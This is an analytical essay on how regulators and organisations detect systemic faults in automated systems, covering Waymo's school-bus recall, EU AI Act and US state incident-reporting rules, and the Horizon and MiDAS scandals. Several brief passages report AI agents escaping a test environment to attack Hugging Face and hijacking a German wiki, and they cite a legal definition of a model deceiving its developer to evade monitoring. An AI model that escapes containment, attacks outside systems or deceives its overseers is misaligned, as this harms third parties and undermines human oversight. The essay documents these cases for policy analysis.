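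NHTSA's total count is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Unlike the incidents NHTSA counted, most of the cases that the school districts made public by mid-January happened before the update was complete. There were 25 before and six after, including one on 14 January that the NTSB mentions. Either many more followed, or NHTSA is counting incidents from other sources, such as Waymo's own reports.

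Waymo's claim about citations is strong evidence if it is accurate. At the old rate, Austin alone would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query, and chance could not plausibly explain a drop from 30 to none. The rule of three puts the new rate in Austin below 0.15 a week, which still allows about five violations in a school year. The calculation holds only if Austin kept checking its video and Waymo's cars kept driving near its buses. Some incidents also lead to no citation, including the 22 September event that Waymo lists as the first.

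The two statements can both be true. If both the incidents and the citations stopped after March, then most of the incidents happened in about 28 school weeks, 13 before the update and 15 between the update and the end of March. For more than half to fall in those 15 weeks, the weekly rate could have dropped by at most about 13% after the update. The November update would then have done little, and some later change would account for the improvement. More cars on the road, or more careful searching after the publicity, could also explain a high count that winter. NHTSA can check this by dividing incidents by encounters for each software version, using the information it requested in December 2025.

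### Should the cars have stopped at school hours?

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. One video showed a car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo declined to suspend service and said its recent updates were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

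Waymo's best argument is its overall record. The company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. If Waymo stopped service for eight hours a day, many of its passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and if these figures are right, more people would get hurt. None of the school-bus violations had led to a collision.

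Human drivers also pass school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo car did. Waymo's safety chief claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers "in this important area".

Austin's figures can't confirm that, because they don't show what share of the vehicles that met stopped school buses were Waymo's. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds from August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 1 in 350 of those citations. If Waymo's share of the vehicles was 1 in 100, its cars were about three and a half times less likely than other drivers to pass a stopped bus. If it was 1 in 1,000, they were almost three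 times as likely to.

The overall record also doesn't measure the risk the district raised, which was the risk to children getting on and off buses. The absence of collisions is weak evidence about that risk because, by the rule of three, 25 violations without a collision are compatible with a collision in up to about one violation in eight.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. The case didn't involve passing a school bus, and Waymo argued that its car had slowed greatly before the impact. The crash still gives some support to the district's view that school hours need extra care.

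The district's demand for a guarantee went too far, since no developer can prove that its cars will never break a rule. But the district had a strong case for a temporary restriction. Waymo knew about the fault and, after 1 December, knew that violations had continued with the new software. It should have had to show that the violation rate had fallen before carrying on as usual. A narrower restriction might have given the children most of the protection with less disruption to the service. Waymo could have kept its cars away from streets with school bus stops at pick-up and drop-off times, or stopped remote staff from releasing a car that was waiting for a bus.

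### Floods and construction zones

Waymo did restrict its cars first in two later recalls. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by barring its cars from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 systems. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

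Waymo responded faster here than in the school-bus case, and after a single event. The response was also easier, because Waymo knew which conditions to avoid and could avoid them by changing its maps and weather rules, without understanding or correcting the software fault. Floods are also occasional, while Austin's demand would have kept the cars off the road for about eight hours every school day.

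The other recall shows that a restriction can end too soon. In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Some of the cars had failed to recognise the zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards, and better information about closed ramps would not have corrected either fault.

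Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. In June it decided to recall 3,871 systems. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The condition for lifting the second restriction was better because it required Waymo to address the cause, not just remedy the events it had already seen.

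## What must developers report, and can regulators see patterns in the reports?

NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a television station aired a video. It then had to ask Waymo for the software versions and encounter counts that could show whether the cars shared a fault. A good reporting law would give regulators such facts without waiting for someone to film an error. How well a law does this depends mostly on which events companies must report.

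### Grave events and rising numbers of minor ones

Many reporting laws cover only individual severe events, such as a product killing or seriously injuring someone. Other laws also require a report when minor incidents become more frequent, which medical regulators call trend reporting.

EU law on medical devices includes both duties. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), manufacturers must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents. This applies only if the increase could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks. A later draft of questions and answers from the European Commission repeats this wording, which suggests the duty has not changed since 2017.

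Suppose 20 hospitals use the same software to measure lung nodules on scans, and each normally finds one wrong measurement a month. An update then makes the software overstate the size of nodules on images from one make of scanner, and the average doubles to two per hospital. At worst, a patient gets an unnecessary follow-up scan, so a law that covers only serious events requires no report. As with the firms that shared a hiring model, each hospital sees too few errors to suspect a fault. But the manufacturer hears of 40 errors instead of 20, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. Article 88 requires a report if the extra scans could upset the balance of benefits and risks, even though no single error was serious.

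Casus Consulting lists examples from the draft EU guidance, including a rise in skin rashes from adhesive patches. The guidance also covers "expected erroneous results", a term from the parallel rules for laboratory tests. This approach may be the best legal model for AI errors, because under it some wrong results are expected and the question is whether they have become more common.

Trend reporting has weaknesses too. Manufacturers choose the statistical method, the observation period and the baseline, although they must document these in advance and national authorities can make their own assessments. A test for increases will also miss a fault present from the start, like the one that made an audit agent treat every document as an invoice. A law for AI would therefore need a limit on the error rate as well as a test for increases.

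The choice of method also determines how many false alarms regulators receive. If 1,000 companies each tested their error counts once a month at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 600 reports a year. With the control-chart limits from the benefits example, chance would produce about 33, few enough for a regulator to reasonably investigate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

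The EU AI Act sets separate monitoring, reporting and correction duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides benefits claims. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Spanish AI regulator, AESIA, has published a guide to this monitoring. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the provider turns operating data into indicators and sets automatic alerts for changes in them. A provider that did this would have most of what it needs for a trend report.

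But Article 73 requires a report only after a serious incident. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the definition as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
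- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The word "leads" excludes near misses. The Medical Device Regulation is broader because it also treats an incident as serious if it might have led to death or a serious decline in health. None of Waymo's known school-bus violations caused a collision, so a law that counted only actual injuries would not have required reports of them.

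The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton, an American law firm. But a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If a benefits system wrongly refuses 3,000 claims a week because it uses last year's income limit, the provider may have nothing to report under Article 73. The refusals would count as a serious incident if they broke an EU rule that protects fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against an ethnic group, but someone would first have to notice that pattern.

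Article 20 partly fills the gap. A provider with reason to believe that its system no longer meets the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell the authorities if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Because Article 15 makes providers declare how accurate their systems are, a large rise in errors could trigger these duties. But the provider has to conclude that the system breaks the rules or is risky, and it can easily put off that conclusion while the rise is unexplained.

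The Act also shortens the deadline for reporting a serious incident to two days if there is a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three EU countries at once. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about patterns, but it only changes a deadline, so the Act has no equivalent of Article 88. AI systems that are medical devices still have to follow the medical rules, so trend reporting applies to a scan reader but not to a benefits system.

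### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The 2026 amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 20 applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

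The amending law does not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which were originally set to start on 2 August 2026. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems now start on the later dates, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms. This probably means that providers have no high-risk systems to monitor or report on until then.

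The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Providers and users of existing systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits agency that installed faulty software in early 2027 might therefore run it for more than three years before the duties applied.

The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission announced the Article 73 draft on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to be public. Guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires is due by 2 September 2027.

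The delay gives the Commission time to deal with criticism of the draft. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system causes one harmful event. They point to German petrol stations, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the companies. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They want the guidance to recognise harm from interactions between systems and from several events together.

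Their criticism is sound, but better guidance would solve only part of the problem. The Act does not list petrol pricing as a high-risk use, so Article 73 would not normally cover it whatever the guidance said. Guidance also can't create a duty to report a rise in minor errors, because the legislators tied reporting to serious harm. That would require another amendment.

One change in the 2026 law could help regulators see patterns. Providers normally report to the national authority where the incident happened. Under the new rules, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which will pass the information on. The same applies to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a fault in one of these systems causes incidents in ten countries, the AI Office will receive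 all the reports.

### Rules for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties, which apply to the model rather than to a particular use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

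In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. The details for Illinois come from an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states.

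| Rules | Models covered | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
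| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary written after the signing, confirms the law's deadlines. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait to report until it has finished investigating.

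The Illinois bill covers few events, however. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, theft of or changes to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, if this causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

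A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If a chatbot told 60 people to take a dangerous dose on 60 different days, the developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents, none of which qualified. The single-incident requirement therefore excludes harm that a shared fault causes through many separate errors. The rule on deception is broader in that it does not require anyone to have been hurt.

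The bill also has weak points in enforcement. All developers of covered models must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face a fine for not reporting. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 315 is the first American law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the engrossed text, though, the yearly audit covers a developer's published safety framework and its transparency reports. The framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents, but the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them all.

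The EU code does more to reveal shared causes. Developers may report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports should include a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in their monitoring, including near misses. Developers don't have to send this information until a serious incident occurs, but their reports on it can then alert the AI Office to many minor incidents as well.

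In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. They consider it reportable under the EU rules but warn that future incidents may not be. If engineers stopped an escape before it did serious harm, it could reveal the same fault without meeting the definition of a reportable incident.

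OpenAI also filed a report about agents that took over a disused German wiki in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The AI Office also has limited capacity to examine such reports. The Next Web reported in July that the unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 people.

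### Can regulators see patterns?

Suppose a high-risk system normally causes four serious incidents a year across ten EU countries, and a new fault raises the number to 12. Each country receives only about one report on average, which is weak evidence of a fault. But without the fault, a total of 12 or more would occur only about once in 1,100 years. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents, so Commission staff could see this pattern if they compared the reports.

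Under-reporting quickly weakens the evidence. If providers report only one incident in four, the Commission will see an increase from one a year to three, but chance would produce three or more reports in about one year in 12 even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. Reporting rates this low are realistic. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of how often doctors and others report the side effects of medicines. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. AI developers may do better because their systems keep logs, but silent failures often don't appear in logs.

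A legal duty to report incidents does not make companies' counts comparable. In June 2022, NHTSA published the first ten months of data from an order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes and Hondas for 90. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to compare manufacturers, because they did not show how many cars had the systems or how far people had driven with them. Many Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous because it learns of more of its crashes.

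Public databases have the same problem, and they also depend on what journalists choose to cover. The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other public reports of harm from AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. AI systems may have become more dangerous, but people also used them far more, and newspapers paid them more attention.

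Duplicate reports can make a problem look larger than it is. The AI Incident Database groups news stories about the same event, but regulators may find it harder to match reports. A developer might have to report the same serious incident in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. From 2029, Illinois will publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals. If all three states published only such totals and each listed three incidents, there could have been anywhere from three to nine incidents, and a reader could not tell which.

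The categories don't match either. Under the EU code, the theft of a model's weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. In Illinois, the same theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. If the EU received five reports of theft and Illinois none, regulators couldn't tell from the difference where thefts occur.

The contents of a report may matter more than the number of reports. An Illinois report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. It does not have to include the model version, the suspected cause or the number of times the model faced a similar situation. NHTSA had to request all of these from Waymo. Requiring them would add little work for a developer that had investigated properly, and would let regulators group incidents by cause and calculate rates.

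### Confidential reports or public ones?

Companies and their staff have reasons to keep quiet if a report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe safety problems in confidence. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

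The system's main advantage is that it collects near misses that nobody else would have recorded. NASA is also easier to trust because it has no power to punish pilots. But the reports are voluntary, so they are better for discovering hazards than for measuring how often they occur. NASA treats the number of reports about a problem as the minimum number of times it happened.

This arrangement would suit an engineer who accidentally gives an agent too many permissions, or a remote worker who looks at a school bus and mistakenly tells a self-driving car that it is not one. It is less suitable for their employers. A pilot gains little from hiding a fault in the aircraft and may be on board the next time it fails, whereas a company can profit from selling a faulty product for another year. Immunity in exchange for a report would reduce the company's reason to fix the fault early.

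Illinois's bill exempts incident reports from public-records requests but gives developers no immunity. They must send the reports to the attorney general, who can sue over violations of the act, so a careful developer may have its lawyers write a report that reveals as little as possible. The bill also protects employees who disclose serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only staff responsible for critical safety incidents who raise concerns about catastrophic risks or violations of the act, so an engineer who notices a pattern of minor errors may not be protected.

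Unlike confidential reports, public disclosure lets people outside the company and the regulator look for the same error. Austin's school district, for example, might not have checked its bus cameras if Waymo had reported the Atlanta case only in confidence. Publicity can also inflate the counts, but finding more real cases is worth it if regulators allow for the inflation.

Regulators could protect staff from penalties when they report near misses and honest mistakes to a body with no power to punish them. Once a company knew that a fault affected a product in use, regulators could require it to publish the fault, the affected versions and the number of known cases, leaving out details that would help attackers. The company would remain liable for harm, and a confidential report would not protect it if it then left the fault in place.

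## What happens when a systemic failure is handled as many individual mistakes?

When nobody connects the complaints about a faulty system, each person it harms has to prove alone that the computer is wrong. Two of the best-documented cases are Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, and MiDAS, which the state of Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Both were conventional software that followed rules people had written, but a trained model could do the same damage if an organisation handled complaints about it the same way.

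### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu, in branches across the country. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. If Horizon recorded £5,000 more than the branch had, the subpostmaster usually had to pay the difference. But faults in Horizon could create shortfalls when no money was missing. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's Press Association report *Post Office scandal*, and some went to prison.

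Subpostmasters and journalists saw the pattern first. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and by September a group of subpostmasters had organised, according to a timeline in its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Seven complaints among thousands of branches couldn't show how often Horizon went wrong, but they were a good reason to search its records for a shared fault.

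The Post Office instead treated each shortfall as one person's debt or theft. Many subpostmasters later recalled its staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. When subpostmasters covered a shortfall from their savings, the error disappeared from the accounts and the case looked settled. Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the Post Office took in millions of pounds this way and recorded the profit without asking why the numbers didn't add up. Because the fault brought money in, the Post Office lacked the usual financial reason to investigate.

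The Post Office knew about every shortfall, and Fujitsu kept records of Horizon's known errors. Combining this information could have linked the complaints. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm the Post Office had hired, reported that the Post Office had told it of two faults affecting 76 branches. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office dismissed the firm in 2015, ended a mediation scheme for subpostmasters, and spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame.

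About 550 of them sued together, which gave one judge a reason to examine the whole system. In December 2019, more than ten years after the first seven stories, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)* that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, without waiting for courts to review each one.

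Redress is still incomplete. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 people, an average of roughly £120,000, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government had settled 87% of the claims it had received. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that a parliamentary committee criticised Fujitsu for not saying how much it would contribute or when.

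The public inquiry into the scandal, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), devoted the first volume of its report to the human impact and compensation. According to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*, the inquiry criticised the Post Office and its lawyers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" in many compensation cases. People who had already had to disprove a wrong account of their branch then had to argue over how much they had lost.

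### The presumption that computers work

A rule of evidence made Horizon harder to challenge. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to show that the computer was reliable.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly or that any malfunction hadn't affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement because it thought that proving reliability was becoming impractical and that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was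 still installing Horizon.

The presumption saves time when nobody seriously disputes a record, such as a list of phone calls. But it suits a machine that either works or is broken, while a software fault can stay hidden until an unusual transaction triggers it. To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of such a fault, but the best evidence was in records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

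Even very reliable software can lead to many false accusations if real theft is rare. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software creates a false shortfall in 1 account in 100,000. That is about five false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 20, one in five people the Post Office accuses is innocent, although the software is right 99.999% of the time. The court needs to compare how often the software creates a shortfall with how often managers steal, and it can't do that by presuming that the software is generally reliable.

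Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. This was only a call for evidence, so the presumption applies until Parliament or the courts replace it. A modest reform would keep it for undisputed records but require anyone who uses software to accuse a person to disclose the software's known faults, recent changes and similar complaints. Disclosure would take a prosecutor little work if the system had a good record, and would give the defence leads to investigate if it didn't.

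### MiDAS

Michigan began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to look for discrepancies in the records of people who claimed unemployment benefits. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state seized wages, tax refunds and other assets from people it had falsely accused, according to the summary of their lawsuit in the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

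Claimants and their lawyers challenged the pattern in court in 2015. Until then, the usual remedy was for each claimant to challenge the decision in her own case, and she could lose without anyone examining that decision. Lillian Scott received benefits from November 2012 to March 2014. The state's appeals commission ruled that she had waited too long to challenge the fraud finding, and a trial court agreed. In *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that ruling, but the state's Supreme Court sent the case back. The Court of Appeals was considering it again in May 2023, nine years after her last payment (*Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity*, 2023). Deadlines reasonably limit old disputes, but they hide a shared fault if the organisation counts every late appeal as a closed case.

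The agency held all the records it needed to find the fault. It stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). When the state reviewed some of the fraud findings, it found that 93% were wrong. If those cases were typical, an audit of 20 would have turned up 18 or 19 wrong accusations.

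A later review gave a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff had checked 14,454 of 28,000 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The two reviews seem to have covered different groups of cases, so neither percentage should be applied to the whole system. A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed many findings because the employer had not supplied the weekly wage records needed to support the accusation.

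The second review did identify a common cause. In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,200 for the quarter, which averages $400 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits, although every number in her file is correct. Averaging would produce the same error for almost anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

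Michigan took longer to explain this than to stop it. Gongwer, a news service that covers Michigan politics, commented after a 2019 court ruling that the state had never really said whether MiDAS had malfunctioned or had worked as designed with the wrong settings. The wage averaging suggests the second explanation, because the agency had chosen that practice. An engineer who checked only whether the software met its specification might therefore have found nothing wrong.

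Redress came more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the group lawsuit could go ahead, but only for people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS started. In July 2022, the court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that these people could seek money from the state. In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of less than $7,000 each. The delay postponed payment and also let the time limit exclude people whom the same system had accused earlier.

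### Fabricated citations in court

Courts are dealing with a fault in language models one case at a time. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

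Charlotin's recent figures are incomplete, so the apparent fall in cases may not be real. His database listed 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter total, so some of the additions must have been older decisions. More older decisions will probably be added.

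The total also isn't an error rate. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, not all fake citations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares an earlier American count with about 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives one documented problem in about 41,000 cases. But many of those cases involved no AI, some fake citations escape notice, and nobody has counted the filings that people prepared with AI.

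Judges mostly ask what the person in front of them did. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Focusing on the lawyer's conduct is a sensible way to punish dishonesty, but it reveals little about the software. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (79%) did not identify the AI tool. AI companies may have logs of the conversations that produced the citations, and the courts have the resulting filings, but in most cases nobody has matched the logs to the filings.

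There are good reasons to blame the lawyer when a filing cites a case that AI invented. Lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, and Clio argues that this applies to AI just as it does to a typist or a junior colleague. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, so a judge who fines one for citing an invented case is punishing a mistake the lawyer could have caught. This is the main difference from Horizon, where subpostmasters had no comparable way to check the accounts.

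The argument is weaker for people without lawyers. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's count, and for 83% of the Canadian decisions in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Many may not know where to check a citation, or that a fluent and detailed one could be invented. Fines don't seem to have solved the problem among lawyers either. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. AI use grew over the same period, though, so fines may have prevented some cases.

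Charlotin considers hallucinations mostly a technical issue and attributes much of the recent decline to better models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that supports him, in which the newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The analysis was a blog post without peer review, and it tested academic references, not court cases. If replacing the model removes most of the errors while the users stay the same, the old model was at least part of the cause.

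But products built for lawyers can be wrong too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, the court that decided *Fletcher*, now often sees false quotations and false statements of law instead of invented cases.

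The profession's checks are a third place to look. Opposing lawyers, clerks and judges currently find fake citations by hand. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Software can do much of this work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare citations with court records. Lawyers would still have to read what they cite, but a court could run these tools on every filing and return those with citations it can't find, which would help people without lawyers most.

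All three arguments can be right, because stopping an error at any of these points prevents the harm. The fine is the weakest remedy on its own, since it comes after the court has wasted its time. Judges could make each case more useful by asking which product and version produced the citation and recording the answer, even when they hold the lawyer fully responsible. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists had to search published judgments to find at least 25 affected cases this year. Reporting duties could link such cases sooner, but courts can record the tool without waiting for a new law.

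### Mistaking chance for a systemic failure

An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and treat a run of bad luck as proof that the whole system has failed. Suppose 50 hospitals use software that misses 5% of cancers, while their radiologists would miss 8% without it. Each hospital scans 100 patients with cancer a year, so the software should miss about five of them. A given hospital has only a 2.8% chance of ten or more misses. But the chance that at least one of the 50 will have such a year is

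1 − (1 − 0.028)^50 ≈ 76%

If a newspaper reports on the worst hospital, the software there will therefore usually seem to miss twice as many cancers as promised, even if nothing is wrong.

If the regulator responds by withdrawing the software everywhere for six months, radiologists will examine 2,500 patients with cancer without it. They will miss about 200 of the cancers, while the software would have missed 125. The withdrawal will therefore cause about 75 additional missed cancers, and those patients are unlikely to learn that the regulator's decision affected them.

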